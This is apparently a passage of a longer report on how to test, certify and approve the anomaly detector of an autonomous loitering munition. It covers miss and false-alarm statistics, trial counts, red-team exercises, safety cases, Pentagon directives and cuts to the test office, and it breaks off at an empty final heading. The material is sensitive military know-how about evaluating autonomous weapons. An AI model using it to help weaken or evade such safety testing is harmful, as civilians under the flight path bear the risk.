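In December 2021 *Defense One* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force program whose software had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, where it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, the software was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. An anomaly detector that relied on that confidence would have raised few alarms.

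The number of hidden kinds of anomaly limits what the test can prove. Suppose the detector handles all ten hidden kinds well. Even if those ten were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, the detector could still fail on up to 26 per cent of other kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing ten thousand more images of the same ten kinds would not change that figure. Once the developer learns the result for a hidden kind and repairs the fault, that kind is no longer hidden, so the testers should move it to the shared set and replace it.

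*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many research methods for testing AI don't suit defence programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. A tester who has only the finished product can't use a method that needs the network's internal values. The manual addresses this by having testers help write the contract, so that it gives them access to the training data, the model and the developer's training method.

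### What to measure

Five measures appear in most evaluations.

- The **miss rate** is the share of anomalies that the detector fails to flag.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of normal scenes that it flags.
- The **area under the ROC curve** summarises performance at every possible limit. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-alarm rate as the limit moves, and the area under it is the AUROC described earlier.
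- **False alarms at 95 per cent detection** is the false-alarm rate that the army must accept to catch 95 per cent of anomalies.
- The **delay before detection** is the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm.

The label FPR@95 is confusing because it has two meanings. In the photograph studies described earlier it is a miss rate, but other evaluations use it for the false-alarm rate when 95 per cent of anomalies are detected. Anyone comparing two figures has to check which rate each figure is.

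The two-feature distance score from the previous section shows how these measures can give different results. A normal target scores above a limit t with probability e^(−t/2). If an anomaly's features have the same average as a normal target's but k times the standard deviation, the probability of catching it is e^(−t/(2k²)). For illustration, k is 10 for far anomalies and 2 for near ones.

| Limit t | False alarms per check | Flights with no false alarm in 60 independent checks | Far anomalies missed | Near anomalies missed |
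|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.99 | 5% | 5% | 3% | 53% |
| 9.21 | 1% | 55% | 5% | 68% |
| 12.7 | 0.18% | 90% | 6% | 80% |

In this model the AUROC is k²/(1 + k²), or 0.99 for far anomalies and 0.80 for near ones. If nine-tenths of the test images are far anomalies, the average AUROC is 0.97 and the average miss rate at the lowest limit is 8 per cent. Both averages look respectable, but the detector misses more than half of the near anomalies, such as the bus. The developer could improve both averages just by adding more black images to the test. To catch 95 per cent of near anomalies, the detector would have to flag 81 per cent of normal targets, compared with 0.6 per cent for far anomalies. Testers should therefore report every measure separately for each kind of anomaly, and should pass or fail the detector on the kind it handles worst.

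Accuracy is even less informative. The Pentagon's manual defines it as the percentage of correct predictions, so if only one check in 1,000 involves an anomaly, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate. The manual also calls for *recall*, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and *precision*, the share of alarms that are real. At the same anomaly rate and with a limit of 5.99, a detector that runs 100,000 checks flags about 92 of the 100 anomalies, along with 4,995 normal scenes. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real, and an operator who learns this will soon stop reading them.

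Testers should also report more than the average detection delay. Suppose checks come 30 seconds apart, an anomaly can begin at any moment, and each check has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching it. The average delay is 45 seconds, during which the munition flies 1.25 km. But one anomaly in 16 goes unflagged for more than two minutes, because all four checks in that time miss it. An alarm that comes after the last abort point in a dive is useless, so testers should count it as a miss.

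CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operation, so good test results for a component may not carry over to the weapon.

### Setting the limit for a whole flight

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds modest, but the munition checks its inputs 60 times in a flight. If the checks are independent, the probability of a flight without a false alarm is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The average flight has three false alarms. For 90 per cent of flights to finish without one, the rate per check, α, has to satisfy

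(1 − α)⁶⁰ = 0.9,

which gives α = 0.18 per cent. As the table above shows, reaching that rate by raising the limit increases the misses among near anomalies from 53 to 80 per cent. A better detector could improve both figures, whereas a different limit only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

Graded responses make this choice easier. Suppose that each check scores one normal vehicle and that the munition abandons its mission only after two scores above 9.21. About 45 per cent of flights would have at least one such score, but only 12 per cent would have two. Scores between 5.99 and 9.21 would make the munition circle for a second look about 2.4 times per flight, for a total of about 14 seconds. Testers should therefore measure how often each response occurs, as well as how often the detector flags something.

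Checks on a real flight are not independent, because haze that causes one false alarm is still there 30 seconds later. Every row below has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which gives an average of three false alarms per flight.

| How false alarms occur | Flights without one |
|---|---|
| Independently at every check | 5% |
| At 21% per check on one day in five and 1% on other days | 44% |
| In blocks of ten checks that all give the same answer | 74% |
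| At every check of a flight or at none | 95% |

Correlation therefore lets more flights finish, but it concentrates the alarms on certain days. In the second row, hardly any flight gets through a hazy day without an alarm, so the good average doesn't help a commander who has planned an attack for that day. Because of correlation, testers learn more from 600 checks on ten different days than from 6,000 on one afternoon. Correlation also weakens the protection that repeated checks give against misses, just as a shared cause of failure weakens the protection given by a fuze's two safety features.

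The limit also has to be set using the right data. Rainey and colleagues set their limit using simulated radar images, and the detector then flagged at least 16 per cent of real images taken at ordinary angles, instead of the intended 1 per cent. At a rate of 16 per cent per check, if the checks were independent, about one flight in 35,000 would finish without an alarm.

### How many trials are enough

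The formula used for fuzes, (1 − p)ⁿ, applies here too, with p as the true miss rate and n as the number of independent trials. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 299 trials without a miss. If they allow one miss, the condition becomes

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the number rises to 473. To show a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 trials without a miss. "95 per cent confidence" means that a detector at the limit or worse would pass such a test at most one time in 20.

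Good detectors can also fail the test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent meets the 1 per cent requirement but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. With a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing is 74 per cent, or 92 per cent in the longer test, which allows one miss in 473 trials. Testers have to choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one miss and only then extend the test to 473, a detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has almost an 8 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

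These numbers hold only for anomalies drawn in the same way as those in the test. Pooling different kinds of anomaly can break this condition. If testers spread 299 trials over 20 kinds, each kind gets about 15, and 15 trials without a miss show only that the miss rate for that kind is below 18 per cent. Proving the 1 per cent claim for each kind would take 5,980 trials. Repeated images cause a similar problem. If the 299 images show only 30 different buses and the detector treats all images of one bus alike, the test amounts to 30 trials, which show only that the miss rate is below 9.5 per cent.

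The hardest problem is that war will produce anomalies missing from the catalogue. If these make up one-tenth of all anomalies and the detector misses every one, its overall miss rate could still be as high as 10.9 per cent, even if tests have shown that it misses no more than 1 per cent of the rest. More trials on the catalogued kinds would not solve this problem. The army can only add more kinds of anomaly to the catalogue, narrow the weapon's operating envelope or choose a fallback that does less harm when the detector fails.

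### Simulation, the range and an opposing team

At ten flights a day, 299 trials with planted anomalies take a month, and 2,995 take most of a year. Simulation can run that many overnight. It can also test situations that no range officer would allow for real, such as a bus under a diving munition. The Pentagon's manual recommends combining *live* tests (real people and equipment), *virtual* tests (real people in simulators) and *constructive* tests (simulated people in simulated equipment), partly to explore failures safely.

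A simulated trial is useful evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles reality. The 2021 precepts from the U.S. Department of Defense state that the intended user or a suitable agency must verify, validate and accredit any simulation that supports an acquisition decision. A good way to validate a simulation for a detector is to recreate flights from the range and compare the simulated and real results case by case. The detector's real miss rate cannot exceed its simulated miss rate plus the rate at which those results disagree.

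Suppose the detector completes 2,995 simulated trials without a miss, and its answers in simulation match those in flight in all 60 cases that testers also flew. With 95 per cent confidence in each bound, the simulated miss rate is below 0.1 per cent and the rate of disagreement between simulation and flight is below 4.9 per cent. Together, these put the real weapon's miss rate below 5 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence because either bound could be wrong. Another million simulated trials would barely improve this result, but more real flights would. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, since a single simulated miss gives testers a specific case to fly next.

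The range exposes the detector to real vibration, dirt, heat and radio problems, but the crews know the ground, the weather is usually good enough to fly in, and the same few target vehicles appear in trial after trial. Testers should therefore work at different sites and in different seasons.

An opposing team looks for the detector's weakest point. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system that recognised people. Engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking about. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unrecognised, and all eight succeeded by moving or hiding in ways that the training data did not include. If the eight attempts were independent, they are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system missed at least 69 per cent of such approaches, whereas proving that a system works would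 take many more trials.

The main result should be the miss rate for the best method the team found, rather than an average across methods, because an enemy who finds one method that works will keep using it. The test record should also include how long the team searched and how much it knew about the detector. A team with full knowledge of the detector gives a more cautious estimate. If it finds nothing in two days, that is only weak evidence that the weapon is safe, because a longer search might have succeeded.

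### Testing the detector, fallback and operator together

A correct alarm is useful only if the rest of the system responds to it. Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of anomalies and the fallback works in 95 per cent of those cases, so that together they handle 85.5 per cent. If an operator independently stops half of the remaining attacks, the total rises to about 93 per cent. But the failures may share a cause. If jamming both produces the anomaly and cuts the link, the operator cannot intervene, and the fallback may also be less reliable because it needs navigation. Finding the true figure therefore requires testing the detector, fallback and operator link together under jamming.

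To test the detector, testers introduce an anomaly at a chosen moment and measure how long the munition takes to stop the attack and drain its firing circuit. They should do this in every phase of flight, with extra trials just before the dive and just before the last abort point. They also need trials in which the fallback runs into a problem, for example when there are people on the nearest ground that was expected to be empty.

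Whole-chain tests also show the burden on the operator. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, four munitions produce an average of 12 false alarms in half an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. An operator who handles a single alarm correctly in a laboratory might still miss a real one among so many false ones. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. It also covers users' ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

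### Retesting after changes

Retraining produces a new network, even if the developer has changed very little. According to the manual, training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models in different runs. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can also change its behaviour. If a detector passed 299 trials before it was retrained or compressed, those results may therefore no longer be valid.

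The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires suitable tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to confirm that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states and test each one as the Pentagon's operational test office directs. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. An update that let the munition resume searching after a navigation failure, instead of flying to empty ground, would be such a change.

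The directive does not say how many trials a change requires. For the munition, a reasonable minimum would be as follows.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New limit, same software | Recalculate misses and false alarms from stored scores, then fly a few whole-chain trials |
| Retrained recogniser or detector | Run the full catalogue in simulation with new hidden kinds, then fly a fresh sample on the range |
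| New camera or computer | Compare old and new equipment on the same scenes, and measure the worst-case run time |
| New region or season | Collect new normal scenes, reset the limit, then run the catalogue again |
| New enemy practice | Add it to the catalogue and bring back the opposing team |

Retesting delays updates that an army may need quickly. The same directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, and an army whose enemy has just changed its camouflage will want the update at once. Tests on stored images are fast, since a computer that checks one image per second gets through 2,995 in 50 minutes, but range flights take weeks. Until the flights are complete, the army can use the new software in a smaller operating envelope, for instance only over ground with no road.

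Records from service can show when a retest is due. At a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent per check, 100 flights should produce about ten false alarms. If they produce 25, the scenes, the sensors or the enemy have probably changed. Misses are harder to monitor because they raise no alarm, so somebody has to review a sample of the images that passed.

### What official guidance demands

Section 3 of the directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests against adaptive adversaries, analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. These duties apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. The section doesn't mention anomaly detection. Elsewhere, the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk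 and reliability, but it contains no such thresholds.

According to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the more detailed documents are either instructions and manuals, which set out the department's requirements, or guidebooks, which describe how practitioners can meet them.

The 2024 manual comes closest to requiring a test of the detector. Besides including hidden out-of-distribution examples, tests under the manual should support automatic alerts, disengagement and a return to safer modes, and enable timely detection of *data drift*. But drift is a gradual change across many inputs, and a monitor that detects it over 100 flights may be unable to flag a single unfamiliar bus. The procedures don't name an anomaly detector or set a miss rate. A developer could meet them by showing that the recogniser copes with unfamiliar images, without measuring whether the weapon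 can detect that an image is unfamiliar.

The manual also has an ambiguous passage, which tells testers to account for conditions that may push a system outside its expected bounds by prioritising test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Read literally, this would keep test flights inside the envelope, where the detector would have no anomalies to find. The requirement for out-of-distribution data calls for testing outside the envelope, and testers should follow that requirement instead. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced methods until test procedures for them mature, so it would largely not cover a munition that used a language model to choose its fallback.

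The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, which is advisory, has chapters on adversarial testing, failure-path testing, runtime assurance and tests after acceptance. Another chapter describes automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries where a system's behaviour changes, which would suit the near column of the catalogue. The table of contents has no entry for anomaly detection. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems more generally. The department concedes on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

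Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports on a March 2026 manual on cyber testing. Such testing is relevant to the detector because an intruder who can alter its limit doesn't need to deceive it. In a review of how the Pentagon buys and tests weapons, GAO, the congressional auditor, recommended that test policy require early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and *digital twins*, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The department fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

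JSP 936, the British rulebook on dependable AI, says teams should verify and validate their systems throughout each system's life. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, also call for testing across a system's life, within well-defined uses, and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. An anomaly detector could help to satisfy that last principle, but the principle doesn't say how to test one.

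The developer therefore has to set the project's own requirement for the detector. It might read: "The detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of each listed kind of anomaly, at 95 per cent confidence, and 90 per cent of normal flights finish without a false alarm." On the illustrative figures above, the distance score would fail that requirement badly, and the developer should know that before buying the airframes.

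### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created to give independent oversight of major weapons programmes, wrote the 2024 manual. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Later reports give larger cuts because they count authorised posts, including vacant ones. By that count, the civilian staff was to fall from 126 to 30, and had recovered to 45 by September 2025.

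Hegseth's stated reasons for the cuts were efficiency and speed. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he described a wider policy of accepting more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. This policy has a real argument behind it, because soldiers can also die waiting for a weapon that is stuck in testing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

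Critics also questioned the motive for the cuts. Unnamed sources quoted in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said that the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, finally triggered the cuts. This is plausible but unproven, and the memo does not give it as a reason. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging".

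The best evidence on the effects comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that Congress requested. Its summary, GAO (2026), concludes that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", and reports that the end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites the auditors' finding that the number of programmes under oversight fell by 35 per cent, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some of those that left oversight had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the reductions don't explain the whole fall. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case of this happening.

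Autonomous weapons are more exposed than these totals suggest. The reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), an Acquisition Innovation Research Center study of how to test AI and autonomous systems, lists that directorate's head among its sponsors. The office's staff also reported gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which testers need to judge how well a detector works under jamming.

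The office may not oversee cheap munitions at all. The law requires it to oversee programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons. A munition outside its oversight still has to undergo the tests in Section 3, but the service that wants the weapon would judge its own test plan. Retesting is a particular weak point because the directive relies on this office to direct what data a service collects after the initial operational test and which new operating states it tests. Those duties come from department policy, and Hegseth's memo aimed to remove functions that no statute requires.

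The office has withdrawn its annual reports from public view, even though the law requires it to publish them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that publication helps ensure the department fixes critical faults. The official's concern is valid for an anomaly detector, since an enemy could use a table of miss rates by kind of anomaly to choose what to imitate. But the department could keep that table secret and still publish how many kinds the testers tried, how many they hid from the developer, and whether an independent office had approved the plan.

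## Making the safety case and deciding whether to field the weapon

Officials need more than test results to decide whether to approve a weapon. The developer has to connect those results in a safety case, and officials then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Methods for building the argument

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method that starts with the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The method divides this into claims about operation inside and outside a defined operating context, York's name for the operating envelope. For the claim about operation outside it, the developer must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and then follows a strategy that keeps risk low. The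 loitering munition does these things through its anomaly detector, its abort function and its flight to empty ground.

The method also marks points where the developer must justify confidence in the documents the safety argument relies on, such as the list of hazards. Proving that the munition copes with 20 listed hazards does little to show that it is safe if the list omits a serious one.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", exclude safety work after deployment, and cover only one system at a time. An army that launches 50 munitions with the same software therefore needs a further argument about faults that affect all of them at once.

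The SCSC objectives help a developer find gaps in the evidence at three levels: individual computations, the architecture that tolerates errors in them, and the behaviour of the whole platform. The recogniser's error rate is evidence about a computation. The anomaly detector addresses an architecture-level objective, that the system tolerates inputs inconsistent with its training. Evidence at these two levels does not show that the munition will hold fire over a town, which requires evidence at the platform level. The SCSC working group concedes that its objectives have more theoretical than practical support and are not yet "proven through use".

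In Britain, one set of authorities certifies that equipment is safe to operate, and another trains people to operate it safely, much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver a licence. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a Royal Navy study presented in 2024, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that an autonomous system, which makes its own decisions, falls between the two. They propose a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely", which would cover training data and the behaviour of the AI.

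In the scheme Spayne and colleagues propose, a project must first pass a series of go/no-go questions, including whether the system needs autonomy at all. A successful system receives only interim accreditation, earns full accreditation through extensive use, and can lose either at any time. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers were still checking the model through interviews. The scheme is awkward for weapons because the extensive use needed for full accreditation would take place in war, with civilians nearby.

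A safety case can also give false comfort. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A sensible precaution is to pay a separate team to write an opposing case, in which they try to prove that the weapon will attack the wrong thing.

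### A short safety case for the munition

Take the claim "the munition does not attack outside its operating envelope". It rests on five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The written envelope includes every condition that affects safety | Hazard analysis, measurable limits, independent review | **Weakest link:** war produces conditions that nobody listed |
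| The munition stays within its area and time | Position checks every second, a safety margin, a separate timer | An error shared by both position sources |
| The detector recognises an anomaly in time | Hidden anomalies, range flights, an opposing team | **Weakest link:** look-alikes such as the bus, and an enemy who adapts |
| After an alarm, the munition stops the attack | Trials of the whole chain in every phase of flight | An alarm after the last abort point, or jamming that also disrupts navigation |
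| Units use the approved version in the approved way | Software records, retests, training, mission logs | An untested update, or a commander who sends it over a town |

All five have to hold, so excellent evidence about area and time cannot make up for a detector that accepts buses as targets. The table leaves out the operator because the link to the weapon may fail. The claim should therefore hold without anyone watching, and the operator's contribution should count as an extra.

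No evidence can establish that the weapon never attacks outside its envelope, so the developer should instead claim a rate, such as "attacks outside its envelope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sorties" (single flights). A claim about attacks outside the envelope also omits the recogniser's mistakes in familiar scenes, which need their own branch of the argument.

### The remaining risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the munition meets an anomaly on 2 per cent of sorties, the detector misses 10 per cent of these, and the fallback fails in 1 per cent of the cases that the detector catches. The share of sorties with an unhandled anomaly is

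0.02 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00218.

If half of these end in a wrong attack, the rate is 1.09 per 1,000 sorties. The table shows how this rate depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Wrong attacks per 1,000 sorties | Chance of at least one in 200 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 1.09 | 20% |
| An operator independently stops half | 0.55 | 10% |
| An operator sees the same faulty picture and stops a tenth | 0.98 | 18% |
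| No operator; the detector misses 5% | 0.60 | 11% |
| No operator; the fallback fails in 0.5% of cases | 1.05 | 19% |
| No operator; jamming makes the fallback fail in 20% of cases | 2.80 | 43% |
| No operator; the detector misses 53% | 5.35 | 66% |

Missed anomalies account for 92 per cent of the unhandled cases. Halving the miss rate therefore cuts the risk by almost half, while halving the fallback's failure rate cuts it by only 4 per cent. The last row uses the previous section's illustrative detector, set to its lowest limit, for the miss rate on near anomalies. If most anomalies in the field resemble the bus, that row gives a better estimate of the risk than the first.

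The second row applies only if the operator has information other than the munition's own video.

The 2 per cent anomaly rate may be the least reliable number in the calculation. If it comes from 4 anomalies in 200 trial sorties, the true rate could be as high as 4.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the rate of wrong attacks without an operator would then be about 2.5 in 1,000. The calculation also leaves out errors in normal scenes. If the recogniser causes a wrong attack on 1 in 1,000 normal sorties, that adds 0.98 per 1,000 sorties overall, which nearly doubles the total based on the 2 per cent rate.

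### Who accepts the risk

The Department of Defense directive requires system safety work to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for managing the risk of accidents. The standard rates each hazard by severity and probability. Any death counts as "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories. On the standard's example scale, an event is "occasional" if its probability over the life of an item is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "remote" if it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A catastrophic event is a High risk if occasional and a Serious risk if remote.

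Somebody must formally accept the risk before the weapon exposes people to it. Under the department's acquisition rules, the service's acquisition executive decides whether to accept a High risk, a program executive officer decides on a Serious one, and the program manager decides on anything lower. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree to every High or Serious risk.

The munition normally flies once, so its service life is one sortie. At 1.09 wrong attacks per 1,000 sorties, the risk is High. An operator who stops only one wrong attack in ten lowers the rate to 0.98, which makes the risk Serious, and a less senior official can accept it. A small and doubtful assumption about the operator can therefore change who decides whether to accept the risk. When the uncertainty in the rate spans the boundary between two risk categories, as it does here, the developer should use the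 higher one.

The standard treats software separately because past failures are a poor guide to the probability of future ones. It grades software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how severe a failure could be, and prescribes more analysis and testing for higher grades. The munition's recogniser would need the most rigorous analysis and testing.

Unlike users, the civilians under the flight path have no representative in this process. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues address this by separating the size of a risk from a community's willingness to bear it. Their framework, adapted from work on climate change, assesses the size of the risk from four elements: the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that reduce harm. A munition carries the same warhead over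 a farm as over a market, but many more people are exposed at the market.

Blanchard and colleagues also consider how good the knowledge behind an estimate is. A rate of 1 in 1,000 based on thousands of varied flights deserves more trust than the same rate based on four anomalies. They want a forum of many interested parties to set the limits of tolerable risk, but admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when a weapon may be used anywhere in the world. Their framework is more useful as a checklist for an approving official than as a way to produce an agreed number.

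### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense directive requires US legal reviews to cover modifications as well as new purchases.

A legal reviewer, unlike a safety engineer, has to judge whether, in its expected use, the munition can direct its attacks at military targets and whether commanders can limit its effects. The law does not specify whether 1.1 wrong attacks per 1,000 sorties is too many, but the reviewer still needs the same evidence as the safety case, including the miss rate for buses and the written envelope. A description of only the warhead and the guidance system is not enough to make this judgement.

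Passing an Article 36 review does not make every later attack with a munition lawful. If the reviewer considered only its use over open farmland, a commander who wants to use it near a town needs a new review, and still has to judge whether each attack there is lawful. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result.

### Senior review

For some autonomous weapons, the directive adds a review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

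| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design includes what commanders and operators need | Controls, training and doctrine demonstrably allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
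| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets. The directive does not require a safety case. It also sets no numerical threshold, so two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions on the same munition and both comply with it.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

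- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and engage only equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The loitering munition fits none of these, because it searches for targets and stays in autonomous mode when the link fails. It therefore needs both approvals. A later version needs them again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are different enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The service that owns the weapon makes much of this judgement itself, although a working group can advise on request.

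In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't lift the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so it is narrower than Human Rights Watch suggests in calling it a significant loophole. But the directive doesn't define urgency, give the waiver an expiry date or require anyone to complete the missed review later. When granting a waiver, the deputy secretary could limit it to 90 days and have the review start at once.

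### What is known about its use

According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The policy was then more than six years old. When Human Rights Watch asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

That month's revision of the directive made the review easier to carry out. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that a flowchart and a new working group had turned a vague process into a clear procedure, without major new limits on the weapons. But DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined over several months to say whether they had approved any autonomous weapon. In December 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report periodically on the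 approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but reports to committees need not become public.

The 2019 statement has several possible explanations. The services may have had no suitable weapon to propose. The Congressional Research Service wrote in an earlier edition of its primer that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. Existing defensive systems may have qualified for an exemption. Developers may also have kept an operator in their designs to avoid the review, in which case the policy influenced weapons without producing a formal decision. CSIS called the process "incredibly rigorous" in 2022, but that describes its requirements on paper, and the public has no completed review to check it against.

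### The counter-drone memo

The Pentagon is trying to shorten approvals for systems that detect or stop hostile drones. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, according to ExecutiveGov. Where tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. They must also accept relevant test results and clearances from other parts of the government. If an approving authority does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

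Details in the Pentagon's announcement soften some of this. The 10-day target for legal reviews applies "generally", and the clock starts only when the lawyers have the information they need. As reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the ban on repeating a safety review covers the same system, configuration and use. Retrained software is arguably a new configuration, so a service could still insist on a new review.

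Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official who refuses a request must also sign an explanation. The published accounts mention no duty to explain an approval, so an official who refuses a request has more paperwork than one who approves it. Requiring a short signed statement of the remaining risk for both approvals and refusals would correct this imbalance.

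The memo does not change the rules on how forces may use counter-drone systems, and it does not authorise breaches of the law. Even without the memo, many counter-drone weapons would not need senior review, because an existing exemption covers a supervised gun that protects a base from drones.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, led by a four-star officer. "The pace of war is changing faster than the ..." he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent reports that a planning team called Project Agincourt aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intends to propose a commander by 7 January. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous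 Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to The National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Both may be partly right, since the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation even if the command itself does not.

A provision in a Senate bill, not yet law, would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Testers who work beside the weapon's users learn quickly what goes wrong in the field. But the command would be judging weapons it had promised to deliver fast, just after the Pentagon cut its independent test office. If the provision passes, an office outside the command should still choose the hidden anomalies and publish whether it agrees with the result.

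### Does faster approval save lives?

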